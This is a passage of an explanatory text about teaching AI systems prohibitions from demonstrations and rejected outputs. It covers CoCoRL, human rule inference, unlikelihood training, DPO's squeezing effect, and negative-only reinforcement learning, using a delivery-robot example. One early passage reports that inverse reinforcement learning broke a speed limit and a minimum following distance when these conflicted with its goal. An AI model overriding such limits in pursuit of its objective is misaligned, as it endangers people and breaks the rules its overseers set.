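The main test used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The demonstrations came from programs that had different destinations and driving styles but shared limits, including a speed limit and a minimum distance from other cars. CoCoRL drove safely in every setting and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning also earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, but it broke the speed limit and the minimum distance when they conflicted with its goal.

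Lindner and colleagues also tested CoCoRL on a new task and in new traffic. In the first test, all the demonstrations showed left or right turns, and CoCoRL then had to go straight on. In the second, it learned its limits from traffic with very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both tests. A program that picked the best recorded policy did better than CoCoRL under the original conditions, but it performed poorly on the new task and was unsafe in the new traffic.

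Safety reduced performance here too. When the safe set was small, the program that searched it sometimes found no usable policy, so the car stopped before the intersection, stayed there and earned no reward. The demonstrators in this test were competent, so a car that learned from timid novices would probably spend even more time standing still.

### Policies to ask about

When CoCoRL rejects a policy, the policy may be unsafe, or it may only be unlike anything demonstrated. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues separate these cases by again assuming that each demonstrator did as well as the limits allow. A policy counts as unsafe if it would have earned at least one demonstrator more reward than their own choice did, under every reward function that could explain that choice. The other rejected policies count as uncertain, and Lindner and colleagues suggest them as a starting point for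 a learner that actively asks for more demonstrations.

In the example with three drivers, this test correctly classes the hurried policy as uncertain. But it wrongly rules out a policy that spends 0.19 minutes on the pavement and 0.67 in the cycle lane, which is allowed because both figures are under 0.7. This policy lies just beyond driver A, in the direction away from B and C. Any reward that makes A the best of the three scores this policy higher still, so the test treats it as forbidden, on the assumption that A had a reason to stop short of it. In fact, A was just not a very good driver. With weak demonstrators, it is safer to mark everything outside the safe set as something to ask about.

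### How people fill the gap

People face the same problem whenever they learn a set of rules, because the rules never cover every case. Philosophers call the default that unmentioned acts are allowed *natural liberty*, and the default that they are forbidden *residual prohibition*. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people small systems of rules and asked about acts the rules didn't mention. Those who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, and those who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition.

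The evidence for natural liberty was the more consistent of the two. In experiments with 114 and 49 participants, people who learned prohibitions leaned significantly towards it, while the answers of those who learned permissions did not differ from chance. In a later experiment with 93 participants, a group that learned both kinds of rule differed sharply from the people who learned only permissions, but only slightly from those who learned only prohibitions.

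Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the basic comparison with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that had only two rules. For half of the participants, the rules prohibited mice from visiting the red barn and the yellow barn, and for the other half, the rules allowed these visits. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, which neither rule book mentioned. The average rating was 5.74 after the prohibitions and 1.93 after the permissions.

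Another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. They rated the green barn 4.02 on average, not significantly above the midpoint of the scale, but when asked directly they tended to say that it was not forbidden. Young children are stricter. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules*, published in June 2026, compared 115 adults with 120 children aged four to six and found that children who had learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new acts until the age of five.

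The usual explanation for the adults' answers is that they expect a teacher to know the rules and to choose the most informative things to say. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned that if the green barn were banned, there would have been a separate rule for it. On this explanation, a teacher's silence about an action is evidence that it is allowed, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the teacher is to mention a prohibition that exists.

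Suppose that, before anyone speaks, a place has a 0.2 chance of being forbidden. If the teacher would mention 95 per cent of real prohibitions, silence lowers the chance to about 0.01. If the teacher would mention only half, silence lowers it to 0.11. If the teacher would never think of the place, as with the ambulance bay, the chance stays at 0.2. The mice had a complete rule book, but the volunteers have to produce theirs from memory. People find prohibitions hard to recall until they see the act in question, so the volunteers' silence deserves less weight.

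People also have to decide how far a stated prohibition reaches. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people follow the *size principle*, which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples. If examples are drawn at random from the cases a rule covers, each has probability 1/m under a rule that covers m cases. Suppose a volunteer stages three violations, all in the schoolyard. If the rule covered all four of the town's play areas, three schoolyard examples in a row would have probability 1/64, so they are 64 times as likely under a rule that covers only the schoolyard. But if the volunteer chose the schoolyard just because it was nearest, and not at random, the examples don't favour either rule.

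Ayars and Nichols showed participants examples of someone breaking a rule, then asked them to judge new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, people who saw examples of someone causing a bad outcome extended the rule to other acts that caused one, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) reports that a single example was enough. Ayars and Nichols suggest that most rules people learn forbid causing something but not allowing it, so people expect the next rule to be similar. A robot with the same bias would learn not to let the school's dog out, but it would drive past a gate that somebody else had left open.

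### Choosing a default by what is at stake

Gaus and Nichols argue that a society does better with natural liberty, because new situations keep arising and people need room to explore them. The canal path is a small example of what a strict society would miss. But exploration works well when people can notice a bad result, object, and add a rule before it does much harm, which isn't possible with every harm. Ordinary learners seem to make some allowance for this, since they lean less towards natural liberty when the new act could be harmful.

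A robot can make the same allowance explicitly. Let p be the chance that an unseen act is forbidden, G the gain if it is allowed, and H the harm if it is not. Trying it is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p) G > p H.

The canal path would save three minutes. After the forgetful teacher's silence, p is 0.11, and the robot should try the path only if the possible harm is worth less than 24 minutes of delivery time. After the careful teacher's silence, p is about 0.01, and the limit rises to about four hours. If the possible harm is far worse than that, neither teacher's silence is enough to justify trying the path, and the robot should ask a volunteer before it turns off at the corner.

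## Training a language model to make forbidden outputs unlikely

A language model writes the delivery robot's text messages to people waiting for parcels. The volunteers are poor writers, but any of them can see that a message must not reveal the code to someone's front door or tell a stranger that a house is empty. They could check every message before it goes out, or train a blocker to do so. *Unlikelihood training* instead changes the model itself, by lowering the probability of outputs that someone has marked as wrong.

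### One step of the training

Ordinary training makes −log p as small as possible, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token a person actually wrote. Unlikelihood training adds a second loss for marked tokens. If p is now the probability of a marked token, this loss is

−log(1 − p).

It is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

To see what the loss does to the model, we need to know how it changes with each logit. By the softmax formula, a small rise in the marked token's own logit raises p at the rate p(1 − p). A small rise in the logit of another token j, with probability p(j), lowers p at the rate p × p(j). The loss rises at the rate 1/(1 − p) as p rises. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient:

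- p for the marked token
- −p × p(j) / (1 − p) for any other token j

A training step moves each logit against its gradient, so the marked token's logit falls in proportion to p, and the other logits rise in proportion to their own probabilities. The total rise equals the marked token's fall.

Suppose someone asks why a parcel has come back, and the model has written "The people at number 12 are". A volunteer has marked "away" as a forbidden next word because it would reveal that the house is empty. The table shows one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

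| Next word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| away (marked) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| out | 0.30 | +0.45 | 0.51 |
| busy | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.13 |

"Away" loses 24 percentage points, and "out" gains 21 of them. When the robot ruled out the schoolyard earlier, it rescaled the probabilities of the other routes and kept the ratio between them. Here the ratio of "out" to "busy" rises from 3:1 to about 4:1, so the step favours the word that was already more likely. That doesn't help, because "out" reveals just as much as "away".

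One remedy is to mark all the bad options together. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the rejected tokens to get a total m, and minimises −log(1 − m). If the volunteer marks both "away" and "out", the same step raises the probability of "busy" from 0.10 to 0.31. The paper uses grammar rules to reject any of the 32 most probable next tokens that would be ungrammatical, but a volunteer can hardly check 32 alternatives for every word of a message.

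The push also weakens as the output becomes less likely. In the first example, the second step would lower the logit of "away" by 0.36 and the third by 0.23. Unlikelihood training therefore makes an output rare but still possible, whereas a blocker would rule it out. If one message in a thousand still gives away a door code, a robot that sends a thousand messages has a 63 per cent chance of giving one away at least once.

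### The first experiments

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the method to stop language models from repeating themselves. A model they had trained on Wikipedia articles often repeated itself. In one continuation, it listed a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. When it always chose the most likely next word, 44 per cent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text.

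A rule, rather than a person, marked the negative examples. During the main training, the rule marked every word that had already appeared in the passage, unless it was the correct next word. This reduced repeats to 28 per cent. The model then wrote continuations, and the rule marked the words in any repeated sequence. After 1,500 updates of this second kind of training, mixed with the first, repeats fell to 6 per cent. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's in 82 per cent of comparisons. The model's *perplexity* on human text, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

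In an appendix, Welleck and colleagues used only the second kind of training and reduced repeats from 43 to 25 per cent by marking a random tenth of the model's words, and to 13 per cent by using the rule to mark them. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on knowing which words were wrong. This is probably because a model stuck in a loop gives its next word a very high probability, and the training pushes hardest against such words. So a fall in bad outputs after training on volunteers' marks doesn't prove that the model has learned what the marks meant.

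*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) came closer to teaching a prohibition, as it aimed to stop a chatbot from contradicting what it had already said. The negative examples came indirectly from people. Crowdworkers had matched sentences from conversations to simple facts about the speaker, and the makers of the dataset compared these facts to find sentences that contradicted each other. The training data contained about 110,000 contradictions. Labelling facts takes much less skill than holding a good conversation, so the division of labour resembles the one with the volunteers.

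Before training, the model was more likely to produce contradictions than harmless remarks on another subject, probably because a contradiction reuses so many words from the statement it contradicts. Training made contradictions much less likely, raising their perplexity from 12.5 to 249, while the perplexity of harmless remarks rose only from 36.7 to 39. When one of each was compared, the harmless remark had the lower perplexity 18 per cent of the time before training and 78 per cent afterwards. The model's perplexity on ordinary conversation barely changed. The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 36 to 64.

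The model also learned to judge a sentence by its context. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had already said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said they did. A prohibition on telling strangers that a house is empty needs this sensitivity to context, because the robot is allowed to tell the owner.

### Harmless words in a marked sentence

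Li and colleagues penalised every token of a contradicting sentence. If a volunteer marks a whole message in the same way, the training pushes down the probability of its commas and spaces as well as the door code. The push is proportional to a token's probability, p, so it is strongest on the tokens the model is surest of. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Negative Self-Distillation* that tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and parts of fixed phrases.

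Ordinary training on good text pushes these tokens back up, but not all the way. Suppose that, after the same words, a comma comes next in a good sentences and in b marked ones. The combined loss is

−a log p − b log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = a/(a + b). With nine good sentences for every marked one, the comma ends up at 90 per cent, although it belonged in all ten. With equal numbers it ends up at 50 per cent. Multiplying the unlikelihood loss by 0.01 brings the comma back to 99 per cent in the second case, but it also weakens the push on the door code a hundredfold.

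Pei and colleagues also blame the unlikelihood loss for exploding gradients on confident tokens. The loss does grow without bound as p approaches 1, but by their own derivation and the one above, the gradient on the marked logit is p, which cannot exceed 1. The real problem near p = 1 is numerical, because 1 − p becomes too small for the computer to handle. *Pivot-SD* (2026), which uses the same loss, therefore keeps p slightly below 1 in the calculation.

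### Pushing on what is already unlikely

Running ordinary training in reverse, by minimising log p for a marked token, pushes least on tokens the model considers likely and most on tokens that are already unlikely. This is because the gradient is 1 − p for the marked token and −p(j) for each of the others. The push also never fades, because log p has no lower bound.

Suppose a volunteer has marked a rude word that has a probability p of 1 per cent, while three polite words have 60, 30 and 9 per cent. One gradient step of size 1 to minimise log p lowers the rude word to 0.2 per cent, but it also raises the most likely polite word to 68 per cent and lowers the other two to 25 and 6. After five steps, the most likely word has 97 per cent. Nearly all of its gain came from words that nobody had marked, because the rude word started with only 1 per cent. The same first step on −log(1 − p) would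 have changed each probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. They show that such a step always lowers the probability of the marked output and raises the probability of the most likely other output. The probabilities of the remaining outputs generally fall, and they fall more if the marked output was already rare or if the model already strongly preferred one output. The effect also appears in a simple classifier with a softmax at the end, so it does not depend on anything specific to language.

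This matters in practice because *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common way to train language models on people's judgments, gives rejected answers the kind of push just described. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same question, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and widens the gap between their log probabilities. The push weakens as the gap widens.

Ren and Sutherland trained several small models on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer. During DPO, even the preferred answers became less likely. The lost probability moved to the tokens that were already most likely, and the total log probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models trained for too long with DPO tend to repeat phrases.

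The choice of examples affects how much squeezing occurs. A staged wrong example, such as a rude message made up by a volunteer, is usually something the model was unlikely to write, and pushing down log p causes the most squeezing when p is small. A message that the model wrote and a volunteer then marked is usually more probable, so the push causes less squeezing. With −log(1 − p), the made-up message is harmless but teaches the model very little, because its p is tiny. Under both losses, the volunteers' time is better spent marking the model's own messages.

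Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer rare when DPO began to make them less likely. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those from the usual procedure in 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO and 69 per cent after four rounds of it. A second AI judge preferred them in 60 per cent after the four rounds. The method is reasonable when the rejected answer is merely the worse of two, but it would be a strange way to teach a model to keep door codes secret, because it would first train the model to reveal them.

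### Weakening the push

Several papers from 2026 change the penalty so that it pushes less where pushing does harm. The table compares how four penalties push the marked token's logit.

| Penalty | Push | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Straight line in p | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
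| 1/(2 − p) | p(1 − p)/(2 − p)² | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

*RIFT* (2026) uses a penalty that is linear in the token's probability. Its stated aim is to correct confident errors strongly and unlikely tokens weakly. Once the gradient passes through the softmax, the correction is weak for unlikely tokens, as intended, but equally weak for errors the model is almost certain to make.

Pei and colleagues use the last penalty in the table, which pushes hardest at a probability of two thirds. They multiply it by a *gate*, a number that decides how much each token counts. To compute the gate, they have the model write itself an instruction to reason carelessly, in a way that suits the problem. One frozen copy of the model then reads the problem with this instruction, and another reads it without. The gate for a token is

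max(0, p(careless) − p(normal)).

A comma to which both copies assign a probability of 99 per cent gets a gate of zero. A hasty conclusion to which the careless copy assigns 50 per cent and the normal copy 20 per cent gets a gate of 0.3. A further penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, training collapsed partway through.

This method raised the average scores of three small models on seven sets of mathematics problems by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points. The second model's score on problems from a 2024 American competition rose from 23.8 to 35.8 per cent. The training used no correct answers or human grading.

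Two of their other results make it less clear that the gate finds the real mistakes. By their measure, style words still received at least 2.6 times the average weight of words that carried the reasoning, compared with 5.4 times under an earlier method. The method also worked nearly as well when the frozen copy read an irrelevant Wikipedia passage instead of an instruction to be careless. As with the random marks in the repetition experiment, much of the gain may come from reducing the model's confidence, regardless of which words are marked.

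A bounded penalty has a particular drawback for prohibitions. If the model is 99 per cent sure that the next token is the first digit of the door code, the last two penalties in the table will hardly lower that probability. Pei and colleagues could accept this because their most confident tokens were mostly punctuation. The volunteers would need a gate that exempts punctuation, combined with a penalty that stays strong when the model is confident in a forbidden token.

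Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, address squeezing instead. They multiply the rejected answer's part of the DPO objective by

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(s − 0.1))),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.99 and DPO works almost as usual. At s = 0.1 it is 0.5, and it falls to 0.007 as s approaches zero.

In the smallest model, ordinary DPO lowered the log probability of preferred answers by 11.9 units, which made a whole answer about 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated answers fell by 27.6 units. With the gate, preferred answers rose by 1.2 units and unrelated ones fell by only 1.4. Rejected answers fell by 7.3 units instead of 26.4, which still made them about 1,500 times less likely. Preferred answers became more likely with the gate in all eight combinations of model and dataset. AI judges favoured the gated models' answers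 in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, but these comparisons used only 30 questions.

Mouiche and Bahi also tested Ren and Sutherland's remedy of imitating the rejected answers first. It reduced the damage to unrelated answers from 27.6 to 20.3 units but slightly increased the damage to preferred answers.

The gate adds little risk by leaving a rare answer alone. If an answer has twenty tokens with a typical probability of 5 per cent each, the model would produce that exact wording about once in 10²⁶ tries. The greater risk, which the gate does not measure, is that the model will break the same rule in different words.

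Exempting unlikely tokens from penalties is not always safe either. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. There, pushing down unlikely tokens in wrong answers makes the model's choices less random, and restricting these updates caused training to collapse. The squeezing that damages a model under DPO apparently helps keep training stable in this setting.

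### Which word was at fault

In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the plain unlikelihood loss, with a small weight, to 50,000 wrong solutions that a model had been confident about, which a program identified by checking the final answers. Their smaller model scored an average of 20.2 per cent after ordinary training and 26.2 after training on a better choice of correct solutions. Adding the wrong solutions lowered this to 25.6, and lowered a larger model's score from 38.8 to 37.0. One likely reason is that the loss also penalised the correct steps in those solutions, as happens when a robot learns to avoid every step of a failed run.

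Marking a whole sentence or solution as wrong is easy, but it doesn't show the learner which part is wrong. In "I love running", said by someone who dislikes running, only "love" is wrong. *TTPO* (2026) gives a similar example, a failed geometry solution that treats a horizontal line as vertical. Its method penalises the words "which is vertical" and the false conclusion that follows, but not the coordinates and arithmetic, which could appear unchanged in a correct solution. *Pivot-SD* also penalises only selected tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) defines a score for each token that can identify harmful ones before the training step.

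*FORGE* (2026) looks for the fault in toxic text, using a program that scores toxicity. It works as follows:

1. It scores the text after each new token and finds the first point at which the score passes a threshold.
2. It removes the tokens just before that point one at a time, and measures how far the score falls each time.
3. At the position it decides to repair, it sorts the model's other likely tokens into safe and toxic ones.
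4. It then aims to suppress several of the likeliest toxic tokens together, with the likeliest safe token as a reference point.

When training lowers the probability of "away", the last two steps keep that probability from shifting to an equally bad word such as "out". But removing words one at a time can single out the wrong one. "The people at number 12 are away" becomes harmless without either "away" or "12". If the training penalises "12", the model will learn to avoid house numbers, which almost every message has to include.

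A volunteer would know which of the two was the problem, and could highlight that word instead of marking the whole message. This takes a little longer but still requires no talent for writing. The right word to highlight is less clear when the message says "The door code is 4417". If training lowers the probability of only the first 4, the model will already have written "The door code is" by then, and most of the freed probability will likely go to other digits. The robot will then send people wrong codes. Marking "code" is better, because after "The door" the message could still have continued with "is blue".

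## Where skill comes from when people supply only the wrong examples

If the volunteers mark every message that gives away a door code, the robot will learn from the marks to stop doing so, but it won't learn from them how to write a clear message. When the robot was learning routes, its skill came from a reward based on travel time and from its own trial and error. A text generator gets most of its skill from *pretraining*, its initial training on a huge body of human writing. How much it can gain from rejections depends on how much skill it already has.

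### Two rejections, before and after pretraining

To complete the message "The people at number 12 are", a pretrained model gave "away" a probability of 60 per cent, "out" 30 per cent and "busy" 10 per cent. The first two reveal that the house is empty. If we rule them out and rescale, "busy" rises from 10 to 100 per cent. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives every token the same probability, so the same two rejections raise "busy" only from one in 50,000 to one in 49,998.

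Judgments of whole messages help an untrained model even less. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible twenty-token messages. Even if 10³⁰ of them were acceptable, the model would produce one only once in 10⁶⁴ tries. The volunteers would say "no" every time, so the model could not tell a better message from a worse one. A single good message would have given it twenty suitable tokens in a row.

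Rejections are more informative when there are fewer options. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) trained a simple program to recognise handwritten digits, using labels that each named one digit the image did not show. The program was right about 95 per cent of the time with three possible digits and about 57 per cent with ten, even though both cases had the same number of images per digit.

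For a model that already has some skill, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive the ideal effect of rejections:

new(y) = ref(y) × (1 − b(y)) / Z.

Here ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives output y, b(y) is the chance that a judge rejects y, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the judge never rejects either of two outputs, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. So if the original model is more likely to produce a clumsy message than a clear one, and the judge never rejects either, the new model will be too.

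To approach this target, the method lowers the log probability of rejected outputs and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, training on rejections alone could quickly collapse. With a strong enough penalty, simulated robots trained on rejections of their own actions learned to stand, walk and run. But the judge was a network that estimated future reward and rejected the worse two of every four actions, so the robots' skill came from a task reward and their own search.

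In another test, the skill came from old recordings. A robot that copied 140,000 recorded attempts at stacking objects, many of them bad, scored 24. When the training also pushed it away from actions that a similar network had rejected, it scored 77. Training with rejections can therefore produce a good policy from recordings of mixed quality, provided that some of the attempts are good.

### Keeping only the answers that people rejected

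In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model less harmful using human judgments. Such training usually uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as in DPO. They found that the preferred answers were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic. When both answers are harmful, training on the preferred one reinforces the harm. Duan and colleagues therefore dropped the preferred answers, arguing that people identify bad answers more reliably than good ones.

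Simply lowering the probability of the rejected answers can destroy the model's other abilities. *Distributional Dispreference Optimization*, or D²O, avoids this by contrasting each rejected answer with answers that the model generates itself. Let

A(y) = log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. A(y) is positive if answer y has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. With y⁻ as the rejected answer and y₁ to y_K as the model's own answers to the same question, the loss is

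−log σ( (β/K) Σ A(yᵢ) − α A(y⁻) ),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The general version allows a different reference model for each term, but the experiments used the original model for both, with α = β = 0.1 and K = 11.

At the start, every A is zero and the loss is 0.69. If A for the rejected answer falls to −20 and the model's own answers stay as likely as before, the loss falls to 0.13. If A for its own answers also falls to −20, the loss goes back to 0.69. Making all answers less likely at the same rate therefore doesn't reduce the loss. Averaging over eleven answers also means that one harmful answer among them has little influence.

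Duan and colleagues tested D²O on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, with about 14,000 questions from a human-labelled dataset. Two scoring programs rated the answers for harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness, where higher is better. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
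| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6 |
| Copying the preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.2 |
| Only lowering the rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.6 |
| DPO on the pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.6 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7 |

D²O reduced harmfulness the most. It outperformed DPO trained on the full dataset, which scored −3.16 with 23 times as many human labels. Two human raters also judged D²O's answers the least harmful. But like nearly every other method, it made the model less helpful.

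The MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, support the idea that learning from rejections avoids passing on low skill. Training the model to copy the preferred answers lowered its score by more than five points, while D²O did not lower it.

But Duan and colleagues guided the model with more than the rejected answers. When it generated its own answers for the comparison, they gave it instructions, some of them moral, to make those answers more varied and less harmful. Without the instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09, about 5 per cent of the full improvement. The model could already write fairly harmless answers when told to, and D²O mostly turned this into its normal behaviour. The volunteers would likewise have to tell the robot to protect people's privacy, as well as mark the messages that fail to protect it.

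Duan and colleagues also tried adding good examples, which they produced with a second small model and filtered with a stronger one. The harmfulness score hardly changed, going from −15.13 to −15.35, but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. So the model had already learned most of what it could about harm from the rejections, and the good examples mainly made it more helpful.

### Penalising only wrong answers

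Mathematics provides a cleaner test of whether rejections can improve skill, because a program can check the answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a right answer usually earns +1 and a wrong one −1. For each problem, the model learns to maximise

Σ p(right answers) − Σ p(wrong answers).

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on each half of this objective separately. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the two halves would have the same effect if training could take every answer into account. In practice, the model writes only eight answers to each problem. The positive half raises the probability of the right answers among those eight, which lowers the probability of right answers that the model did not write. The negative half lowers the probability of the wrong answers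 and, like unlikelihood training, favours alternatives that already had a high probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at least once in 1, 16 or 256 attempts. MATH is a broad set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder American competition.

| Training | MATH: 1 | 16 | 256 | AIME 2025: 1 | 16 | 256 |
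|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |

On a single attempt, penalising wrong answers worked about as well as the other methods. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat all of them. Rewarding only right answers made the model repeat a few solutions that had worked, and with many attempts the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

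Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. After training on wrong answers only, it solved 94.0 per cent of the MATH problems on the first attempt, compared with 94.5 per cent with the reasoning mode on. Training on right answers only did not improve the model. It already had the ability to solve these problems, and penalising its wrong answers brought that ability out.

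Training with penalties alone is less reliable over longer periods. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of updates, but not when they also rewarded correct answers at a tenth of the normal weight. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that a fixed penalty for wrong answers can easily make training collapse.

The method also depends on the model's starting ability, as the untrained text generator would suggest. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two halves on mathematics, where a general-purpose Qwen model was already fairly good, and on logic puzzles it could hardly solve.

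| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 |

The model learned nothing from training on rejections alone when nearly all its puzzle answers were rejected. *AGPO* (2026) describes training on wrong answers as pruning, which requires a model that can already find the right answer by elimination. But training on both right and wrong answers led to much better puzzle performance than training on right answers alone, so the rejections became useful once the model also had some successes to learn from.

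When a model improves after training on rejections, the rejections may have caused only part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues also trained the model with random rewards, and its mathematics score still rose from 40.8 to 57.5, a gain 60 per cent as large as the one from penalising wrong answers. Almost any training of this kind seems to help on tasks a model can already partly do.

### A checker's "no" and a person's "no"

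In these mathematics experiments, a program, not a person, judged the answers and rejected every final answer that did not match the correct one. A model that avoids everything the program rejects has solved the problem, so this rule is the goal stated in negative form, like "don't make bad moves" in chess.

The volunteers' prohibitions rule out much less. The message "Parcel parcel parcel" doesn't reveal a door code or that a house is empty, so a volunteer who enforces only the prohibitions has to allow it. The mathematics results therefore give no reason to expect that marking forbidden messages will make the robot a better writer. For that, the volunteers would have to reject every bad message, which requires knowing what a good one looks like.

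What should carry over is the fallback. When a forbidden message becomes less likely, a well-trained model will usually write another sensible one instead.

The checker can also judge large numbers of answers quickly. One pass through 7,500 problems with eight answers each requires 60,000 verdicts. At ten seconds per message, the volunteers would need about 167 hours to give that many. They could train a program to judge in their place, as the overseers of the Atari games did, but the model would then learn from that program's mistakes too.

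### Skill inside wrong solutions

A solution that ends in a wrong answer can still contain a lot of good work. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* by training a model to copy wrong solutions instead of avoiding them. They used a public collection of long AI-written solutions to make two training sets of 19,000 solutions each, one with right answers and one with wrong answers to the same problems. The comparison model in the first row is the standard instruction-following version of the model they trained.

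| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Trained on wrong solutions | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Trained on right solutions | 52.8 | 39.4 |

Copying the wrong solutions produced about three quarters of the improvement that came from copying the right ones. Yang and colleagues read the wrong solutions and found that the writer often checked its work, corrected errors and tried a different approach. A model can learn these habits even when the solution is wrong.

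This can be reconciled with the work of Zhu and colleagues, who improved a model by making wrong solutions less likely. Their model was learning from its own mistakes, and had nothing to gain by copying itself. Yang and colleagues' model was copying solutions that showed a way of reasoning it did not yet have. Those solutions showed far more skill than the model had, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn much from the failures of weak demonstrators.

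The correct steps in a wrong solution are worth keeping, so Yang and colleagues split wrong solutions into steps and had two AI judges check each one. If both judges marked a step correct, training reduced the penalty for that step or rewarded it.

Some wrong examples are more useful for training than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions that look convincing but end in a wrong answer. They rewarded it most for wrong answers with sound-looking reasoning and penalized it for breaking the required format. They then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own correct solutions to these *plausible negatives*, so the method needs good examples as well as bad ones.

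For a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, the average over seven tests rose only slightly, from 45.1 to 45.6 per cent. (The averages printed in the paper are lower because the sum of the seven scores was divided by eight.) Using ordinary wrong answers instead lowered the average to 44.4. A model apparently learns little from obvious mistakes that it has mostly stopped making.

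For the volunteers, a plausible negative might be "We'll try number 12 again on Monday, when they're back", from which a burglar could infer that the house is empty. Examples like this would probably teach the robot more than crude ones, but people are also more likely to miss them. Di and colleagues could use the correct answers to confirm that their convincing solutions were wrong, while the volunteers have only their own judgment.

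### Good answers that people reject

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes the strongest general case for learning from rejections. Cheng argues that no set of comparisons fully captures what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on the context and on many qualities at once. Prohibitions are separate rules that people can check one at a time, and adding a new one never brings back an answer that an earlier one removed. With enough prohibitions, Cheng argues, almost any answer the model can still give will be acceptable, because pretraining supplies what the prohibitions don't. Cheng presents no new experiments and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples.

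However, if prohibitions only accumulate, mistaken ones accumulate too. Suppose a customer reads Polish, and the model would write to them in Polish 20 per cent of the time, in ordinary English 50 per cent, and with some forbidden detail the remaining 30 per cent. The volunteers reject every forbidden message and none of the ordinary English ones. None of the volunteers reads Polish, so they also reject 60 per cent of the Polish messages as a precaution.

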